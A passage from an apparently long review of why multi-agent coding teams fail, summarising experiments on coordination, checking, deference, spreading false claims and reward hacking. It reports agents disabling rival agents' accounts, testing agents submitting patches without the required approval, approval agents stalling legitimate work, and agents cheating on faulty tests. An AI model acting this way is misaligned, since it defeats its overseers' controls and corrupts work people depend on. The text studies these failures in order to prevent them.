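CooperBench therefore doesn't show whether a manager would remove the loss, and later results are only suggestive. *Relic* (2026), which introduces a system for organising lasting teams of agents, compares published results on 469 CooperBench tasks. The best team with a lead agent succeeded on 74.4% of them, compared with 59.1% for the best team of equals. These teams may also have differed in other ways, such as the models they used.

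In a check on 47 tasks, every agent used Claude Opus 4.6. The single agent solved 26 tasks and the standard team of two solved 13, so the team still solved half as many with a newer model. Relic's own team of two, which had no fixed lead, solved 28. Better organisation can evidently recover the loss without a manager, although the difference between 28 and 26 is too small to show that the team was better than one agent.

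Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of much larger teams, in which groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum and a code repository. One version of the instructions told the agents only to form teams, another specified the types of team, and a third made one agent the chief executive, who assigned work to the rest.

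The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. This suggests that naming a leader is not enough to coordinate a group. But a chief executive who assigns work to dozens of agents has a harder job than a manager who picks the next of four speakers, and an instruction to obey is weaker than software that controls the turns.

The choice of model affected coordination more than the instructions did. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests but merged few of them, because the changes often conflicted and the agents abandoned them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of theirs, largely because the agents avoided one another's files. Only Sonnet 5 had both a high merge rate and a substantial amount of shared code. A high merge rate alone is a poor sign of cooperation, since agents can achieve it by working separately.

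Agents running on the same model can also collide because they make the same choice. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave the same name to their branch, a separate line of changes in the repository. A manager can easily prevent this problem by assigning names or files in advance.

Conflicting instructions did more damage. Anthropic told three agents to port the same server program, each to a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents disabled one another's accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down competing programs. With Mythos 5, 98% of the runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Agents in a group chat would at least see one another's messages, but they could still be given incompatible goals. A developer who tells one agent to minimise the code and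 another to add every safety check should also tell the manager which goal takes priority.

### Failures in checking the result

Failures in checking make up 23.5% of the MAST total, even though several of the frameworks have reviewers or testers. In one case described by Cemri and colleagues, ChatDev checked that a chess program compiled, but not that it followed the rules of chess.

*SWE-Team-Bench* (Wang, Yuan and Jiang, 2026) compares the checks a team completes with the quality of its code. It turns SWE-bench issues into 250 scenarios, each with four or five agents that have private notes and different permissions. An implementer edits the code, a reviewer examines it, a code owner approves the change to specific files, and a testing agent records the tests and submits the patch. Some scenarios add an agent for quality, security or releases, which must also sign off. The teams have no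 manager, and each agent addresses its message to the agent that should act next.

The table compares how often teams completed the required process with how often the official tests showed that they had fixed the issue.

| Model | Completed the process | Fixed the issue | Fixed the issue, among completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 78.4% | 35.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47.2% | 20.8% | 27.1% |
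| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 53.2% | 13.6% | 18.8% |

Most patches with every required approval were still wrong or unusable. One reason is that the agents' testing tool recorded a test run without executing the project's tests, so reviewers could all approve a faulty patch without real test results.

The low success rates also partly reflect how the benchmark works. The agents edited shortened files that began with a comment that doesn't exist in the real project. Across the three models, 328 patches couldn't be applied to the real code, and 225 of those included part of that comment. The percentages therefore understate the agents' programming ability. The experiment also has no single-agent baseline, so it can't show whether dividing authority made the code worse.

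An approval step can stall a team. A fault in the set-up prevented the agents for quality, security and releases from reading some of the records they needed. With Opus 5.5, these agents withheld approval in 120 of 150 runs, and in 114 of those the team waited until it ran out of turns. The limit was over 90 turns, while completed runs took a median of 13. Twenty of the runs that hit the limit already contained a correct patch.

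The other two models more often went ahead without permission. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the testing agent submitted the patch in 49 of the 52 runs where approval was withheld. With DeepSeek-V3.2, it did so in 64 of 68. A group chat with a required critic could fail in either way if the critic lacks the information to decide. A developer can have the manager send such cases to the user and have the software block unapproved submissions.

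Incomplete notes also caused problems. Some scenarios required changes to several files. The opening message listed them all, but the agents' private notes often listed only some. In 25 of the 33 runs where a team missed at least one required file, none of the missed files were in the notes. The agents seem to have relied on the detailed notes for their roles over the complete list in the opening message.

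In 27 runs with DeepSeek-V3.2, the testing agent kept retrying a submission that the software had refused, until the turns ran out. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* associates repeated steps with a shared process, but Wang and colleagues' agents had private records and separate permissions. Keeping agents' information separate evidently doesn't prevent an agent from repeating steps.

### Diffusion of responsibility

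A check can also fail because every agent leaves it to another. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility. People are less likely to deal with a problem when others could do so than when they are alone. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same pattern in teams of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model.

In the clearest case, the team had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions required the program to identify at least 95% of sepsis cases and spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27. Even with no unnecessary treatment, the average cost would be $1,445, so no program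 could meet both requirements.

The safety score was the share of sepsis cases that the program identified. It measured how the agents resolved the conflict between safety and cost, not whether they wrote correct code. A program with no bugs could score low because its developers intended it to save money by discharging more patients.

In the basic team, the manager split the program into eight parts and the coders had no direct contact with one another. The table shows how many percentage points higher the safety score was under four other arrangements.

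| Model | One agent | Team with group chat | Team with safety lead | Team with safety lead and written specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | +59.5 | +54.2 | +78.9 | +84.2 |
| Opus 4.7 | +35.7 | +15.9 | +23.1 | +29.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | +34.8 | −2.8 | +37.6 | +36.1 |
| Opus 4.1 | +4.7 | +6.3 | −0.6 | +10.9 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 | +15.9 | +19.1 |

The basic team scored up to 59 points lower than a single agent. Adding a group chat recovered most of the loss with Mythos Preview, less than half with Opus 4.7, and none with Opus 4.6. Across all five models, the group chat's average gain wasn't statistically significant. The chat was a shared channel where nine agents working in parallel could post, with the project manager coordinating them. Unlike AutoGen's design, it had no manager choosing one speaker at a time, so it is only a partial test of that design.

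The most reliable arrangement combined a safety lead with a written specification. The lead was a coder who was responsible for the safety of the whole program and could change any part of it. The project manager wrote the safety requirements before dividing the work and gave them to every coder. The team then scored close to the single agent or above it. With Mythos Preview, the team scored about 25 points higher, which isn't necessarily better, because identifying more cases also means spending more on treatment.

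To see what had changed, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model search the transcripts for three behaviours: testing the complete program on real data, discovering that it harmed patients, and trying to fix the harm. With Mythos Preview, the basic team did all three less often than a single agent. Coders who saw a problem outside their own part of the program might ignore it, explain it away, or leave it to someone else.

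The single agent scored 24 points higher than the basic team on average, and these behaviours accounted for most of the gap. Among runs with the same behaviours, the estimated difference was four points and no longer significant. This doesn't prove that the missing tests caused the lower scores, because the researchers randomly assigned the team arrangements but not the behaviours. The written specification hardly changed how often agents tested the program or found harm, and seems instead to have made each coder more cautious.

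Review was a less reliable remedy. Srinivasan and colleagues tried giving each coder a reviewer, having the coders review one another, and having the project manager review everything. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Reviewers approved each part separately, and a program made of eight individually acceptable parts can still be unsafe.

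In a small programming group, one engineer usually writes the whole program and the executor runs it, so a problem is less likely to be missed because each agent thinks it belongs to another. That risk grows if a manager divides the program among several coders. In that case, a developer can make one agent responsible for running the finished program on realistic data and let it fix faults in any part.

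The evidence for this explanation is weaker on a second task, a news recommendation program meant to attract views and avoid misinformation. The basic team scored 3 to 17 points below the single agent on safety, depending on the model. Testing, discovering and fixing harm explained only about 16% of the average gap, and that share wasn't statistically significant. Mythos Preview had the largest gap of the five models on the sepsis task and the smallest on this one, so a model's result in a team on one task is a poor guide to its behaviour in a team on another.

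## How agents come to confirm one another's errors

A team can carry out every check and still approve a faulty program. Suppose the engineer in the share-price group ignores the dates and the critic approves the program anyway. The critic may have made the same wrong assumption as the engineer (correlated error), or it may have noticed the problem but dropped its objection when the engineer disagreed (deference). The group may also have made the assumption early on, so that by the time the critic speaks, the plan, the program and the tests all depend on it and would have to be redone (accumulation).

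Each of these can produce false consensus, and a transcript may not show which one did. Giving the critic the program and the user's request several times in fresh conversations can help tell them apart. If the critic keeps missing the fault, the errors are probably correlated, but if it usually finds the fault, something in the group's conversation kept the critic from pointing it out.

### Correlated errors

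Suppose a coder gets 30% of programs wrong. If a critic misses 20% of those errors, 6% of all programs (0.3 × 0.2) are wrong but approved. If the critic shares the coder's blind spots and misses 70%, the figure is 21%. The user sees the same approval either way. If neither critic objects to correct code, the worse one approves 91% of programs and the better one 76%, so the worse critic can make the group look more successful.

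A second critic that also misses 20% of errors, but independently of the first, would cut the 6% to 1.2%. A second critic with exactly the same blind spots as the worse critic would leave the 21% unchanged.

The overlap between current models' blind spots seems to depend on the kind of bug. Zietsman (2026) planted bugs in short Python functions and had coding assistants review the functions without a specification. Claude found five textbook bugs, such as a wrong stopping point in a search, in every run. Another five bugs broke the conventions of particular industries. The table shows how many of five reviews found each of these.

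| Convention | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft fuel reserves | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gas industry's trading day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of medical diagnosis codes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Claude and Codex come from different companies, yet they found and missed the same bugs. The fuel program had swapped the reserve times for jet and piston aircraft, and Claude stated in all five reviews that the swapped times were the official rule. Amazon Q ran on an earlier Claude model but missed bugs that Claude caught, so sharing a model family didn't guarantee the same result. Zietsman chose the bugs to test for shared blind spots, so the results don't show how common such bugs are in ordinary code.

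Tests written by a model can miss the same errors that its programs make. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* compared wrong solutions to programming-contest problems and found that models' mistakes clustered, while people's were more varied. When open-weight models wrote 50 tests per problem, the tests often detected fewer than 60% of the wrong solutions that people had submitted, and the models' own programs passed them easily.

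The more correlated the tests' results are, the sooner the benefit of adding tests levels off. If each test has a probability *p* of exposing a fault and the tests are independent, *n* tests expose it with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If their results have an average correlation *ρ*, they expose about as many faults as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent tests would. With *p* = 0.1, 50 independent tests would expose 99.5% of faults. If *ρ* were also 0.1, 50 tests would be equivalent to about 8.5 independent ones and expose 59% of faults, and adding more tests could not raise that above about 65%.

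This weakness can also affect benchmarks such as LiveCodeBench, which uses a model to help generate its tests. After model-written solutions had passed these tests, the same study resubmitted them to LeetCode, a programming-contest site, and found errors in 20% of solutions to medium problems and 40% of solutions to hard ones. Pass rates on LiveCodeBench, including those for Adversarial Review, may therefore be too high.

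Choosing the most popular answer doesn't help if models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) had ten small open-weight models write ten repairs apiece for each of 525 bugs in Java projects. They compared ways of choosing ten of a bug's 100 repairs, and counted the bug as fixed if any of the ten passed the tests.

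| Ten repairs selected | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| Most similar to the other repairs | 22–25 |
| One from each model | 97 |
| All from the best single model | 112 |
| Least similar to the other repairs | 125–129 |
| As varied a set as possible | 152–167 |

For 205 bugs, at least one of the 100 repairs worked, but the ten most similar repairs fixed fewer than the 42 bugs that the weakest model fixed alone. Choosing by similarity therefore left out most of the correct solutions, which Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues call the "popularity trap". However, part of the loss occurred because ten nearly identical repairs amount to little more than one attempt, so the result doesn't show that a vote on a single answer would do as badly.

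Similar behaviour is better evidence that programs are correct than similar text. *Enhancing LLM Code Generation with Ensembles* (2025) describes a system that combines textual similarity with a search for inputs on which the candidate programs behave differently. The system did better than the individual models on HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. However, programs based on the same misunderstanding will also behave alike.

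### Deference

The critic in Adversarial Review backed down after finding a real bug, so the error didn't come from a shared blind spot. *CoopetitiveV* (Mi, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes similar behaviour in a team that writes Verilog, a language for designing hardware. One agent diagnosed each failure and suggested a fix, and two others revised the program and its tests. When the suggestion was wrong or incomplete, the revising agents could assume it was right and make the code worse.

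Mi and colleagues don't report how often agents confirmed one another's errors. They added an agent that challenged the suggestions after a failed repair, which raised pass rates on both sets of problems in tests with GPT-3.5.

Agents may not object to an error if they are told it has been fixed. In an example from *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), an agent noticed a bug in a short function but approved the same faulty code when it included a comment saying the bug had been corrected. Comments like this could mislead all six systems in the study.

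Agents may also give up a good answer for the sake of agreement. Zietsman cites experiments by Pappu and colleagues (2026) in which teams performed up to 37.6% worse than their best member, even when they knew which member was the expert.

A tester can accept a faulty program's behaviour as correct without any discussion. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, collected faulty programs from five models and had the models write tests. The tests detected about 14% of the faults when the faulty program was already in the conversation, and about 25% when the models saw only the task description. Both rates are low partly because the researchers left out the faults that were easiest to detect.

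The tests written after the code often triggered the fault but didn't flag it, which suggests that the models had taken the program's wrong output as the expected one. Asking them to reason step by step or check their tests didn't close the gap. Once a model had seen the code, adding the task description raised detection by only 1.9 percentage points. A tester in a group chat may therefore accept a faulty program's output as correct even though the user's request is in the same transcript.

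### Accumulation

If the critic objects right after the engineer's first message in the share-price chat, only the program has to change. Later, there may also be a saved file, a summary for the user and a test that expects $4,000. These agree with one another, so the correct figure of $2,000 may look like the mistake.

In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed one false claim through teams of agents built with six frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a data source into one agent's instructions and counted how many agents came to rely on it. Every agent eventually did in five of the frameworks, including AutoGen, where the team was a group chat with a reviewer.

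In Xie and colleagues' model of the process, each agent that repeats a claim gives the others another chance to adopt it. If each repetition succeeds with probability *β* and *k* agents repeat the claim, an agent that hasn't adopted it yet does so in the next round with probability

1 − (1 − *β*)^*k*

In later AutoGen runs, where the researchers presented false claims more persuasively, the best-fitting *β* was about 0.36. At that value, one agent repeating a claim would convince another 36% of the time, and three would do so 74% of the time. The fitted chance of an agent dropping the claim in any round, *δ*, was only 0.2%. In the model, a claim starts to spread when *β* multiplied by a measure of how closely the agents are connected exceeds *δ*. For *n* agents that all read one another's messages, that measure is *n* − 1, so larger groups are more vulnerable.

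In two frameworks where a supervisor directs the workers, a false claim from the supervisor reached every agent, while the average spread of a false claim from a worker was 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. In a group chat, this risk arises mainly when the manager writes the plan.

Xie and colleagues also corrected a claim at different points in a run. The claim had affected 1.0 rounds on average when they intervened at step two, 2.9 at step four, and 3.9 at step six. However, the measure counts the faulty material produced before the correction, so it rises almost automatically with delay. It doesn't show whether late corrections fail more often or how much work they require.

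The false notice may also have spread more easily than a typical programming mistake. The agents may have had no way to check it, whereas an executor can sometimes expose a faulty program by running it.

### Faulty agents and team structure

Huang and colleagues tested how teams perform when one agent keeps making mistakes. Without telling the other agents, they either changed that agent's instructions so that it made hard-to-spot errors or automatically altered parts of its messages. The tasks were programming, mathematics, translation and judging texts, and the agents ran on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o.

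Teams that passed work along a chain lost an average of 23.7 percentage points. Teams of equals lost 10.5 points, and hierarchical teams lost 5.5. Programming was the most vulnerable task, with an average loss of 22.6 points, because one wrong line can make a whole program fail.

The size of the hierarchical teams' advantage is uncertain, because the paper's conclusion gives their losses as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors. The researchers also tested only two systems of each type. They used one of the chains and one of the teams of equals only for programming, which may have made those structures look worse.

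Huang and colleagues think the hierarchical teams did better because an agent at the top saw several versions of the answer. The manager of an ordinary group chat with one engineer lacks this advantage because it has only one program to consider.

The researchers then added two kinds of checking to a chain of analyst, coder and tester. They told each agent to challenge the work it received, and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected every message. The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems solved.

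| Errors introduced | No added checks | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 76.8 |
| By changing the coder's instructions | 43.3 | 75.0 |
| By altering its messages | 40.9 | 73.8 |

With the changed instructions, the checks recovered 96.4% of the loss, which is the paper's best result. But when the researchers added no errors, the same checks gained only 0.6 points, or one problem out of 164. They caught the errors the researchers added but almost none of the ones the model made on its own. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, although the remaining problems may have been too hard for the model.

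### How cheating spreads

Agents can also copy one another's bad practices. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. Each programming problem had one faulty test that every correct program failed. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the program pass the faulty test anyway.

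Most of the experiments used GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team's instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

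Rejecting a cheat wasn't enough to stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. Similarly, when software built by Xie and colleagues flagged false claims but left them in the messages, the final work was free of them in 3.1% of runs, hardly better than the 2.2% with no defence. A group chat keeps rejected programs in the shared transcript, so it may have the same problem.

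A warning from an honest agent helped if it came early enough. When the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the cheat, a warning in the team's chat cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 of 84 to 18 of 84. When the record showed that the system had accepted it, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. This is a reason to have the critic speak before the executor reports that the tests have passed.

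The cheating also carried over to new work. Among agents that had seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents whose record had been empty. Starting a new conversation, with a new agent that had only the first agent's notes, removed most of the effect and lowered the rate to 39%.

These experiments gave agents an unusually strong incentive to cheat, since no honest program could pass all the visible tests. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of them. Results varied widely between models and problems. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 GPT-5.6 Luna agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents did so on the second.

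### Remedies and their measured effects

No study discussed here measures any of these remedies in an ordinary manager-led group chat. The table gives the closest evidence for each.

| Remedy | Mechanism it addresses | Closest measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Different models for coder and critic | Correlated errors | Gemini found one of the two planted bugs that Claude and Codex always missed |
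| Independent first drafts | Deference and correlated errors | Varied drafts from ten models fixed up to 167 bugs; the best single model fixed 112 |
| Executable tests based only on the request | Deference | The tests detected about 25% of faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the code |
| Specifications written beforehand | Correlated errors | Checks based on them caught every planted bug |
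| Removing false claims from messages | Accumulation | 88% to 93% of runs gave usable work without the false claim, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages |

Mixing models works best if they are similarly capable. Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues also tested every pair of their ten models on the Java bugs, still allowing ten repairs in total. When each model supplied half the repairs, 17 of the 45 pairs fixed fewer bugs than their better model did alone, by as many as 15. The largest gain, 22 bugs, came from two of the strongest models, which had fixed 112 and 111 bugs alone. Choosing a varied set of repairs made every pair outperform its stronger model. But these models wrote competing repairs, so the results don't show how well one would review the other's code.

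Mixing models doesn't reliably stop cheating from spreading either. In Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues' *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), agents running on small open-weight models led stronger closed models to cheat. Vaid notes that Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 in that study, so a model that resists in one setting may not resist in another.

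In the usual group chat, the manager broadcasts each program before the next agent speaks, so the agents cannot draft independently. To get independent drafts, a developer would have to collect them privately and then share them. Collecting reviews the same way can keep reviewers from influencing one another, as the independent reviewers' higher scores on SWE-PRBench suggest.

A test is reliable only if its expected output is correct. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* found that 50 random inputs per problem detected 81.1% of wrong solutions when a correct program calculated the expected outputs. Using people's correct solutions and past mistakes to choose the inputs raised this to 90.6%. A team working on a new problem has neither a correct program nor a collection of past mistakes, but it can compare its tests with several candidate programs. *Consistency Meets Verification*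 (2026) found that this raised the share of valid tests by between 7% and 39%. However, programs that share an error can all produce the wrong output that a test expects.

A specification can supply a fact that all the models lack. Zietsman wrote executable examples of the correct behaviour for each function, and these caught even the diagnosis error that all four assistants had missed. The comparison unfairly favoured the examples, because Zietsman wrote them to expose known bugs. In the share-price task, someone would first have to think of the case where the high comes before the low, or the critic would have to ask the user about it.

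Xie and colleagues' method for removing false claims splits each message into statements, compares them with statements it has already confirmed, and returns contradictions to the sender. The strictest version also checks every uncertain statement against a knowledge base the researchers built. It used about 57,600 tokens for each usable, uncontaminated result, compared with 21,200 for a faster version without this check and 12,700 when agents reviewed their own messages.
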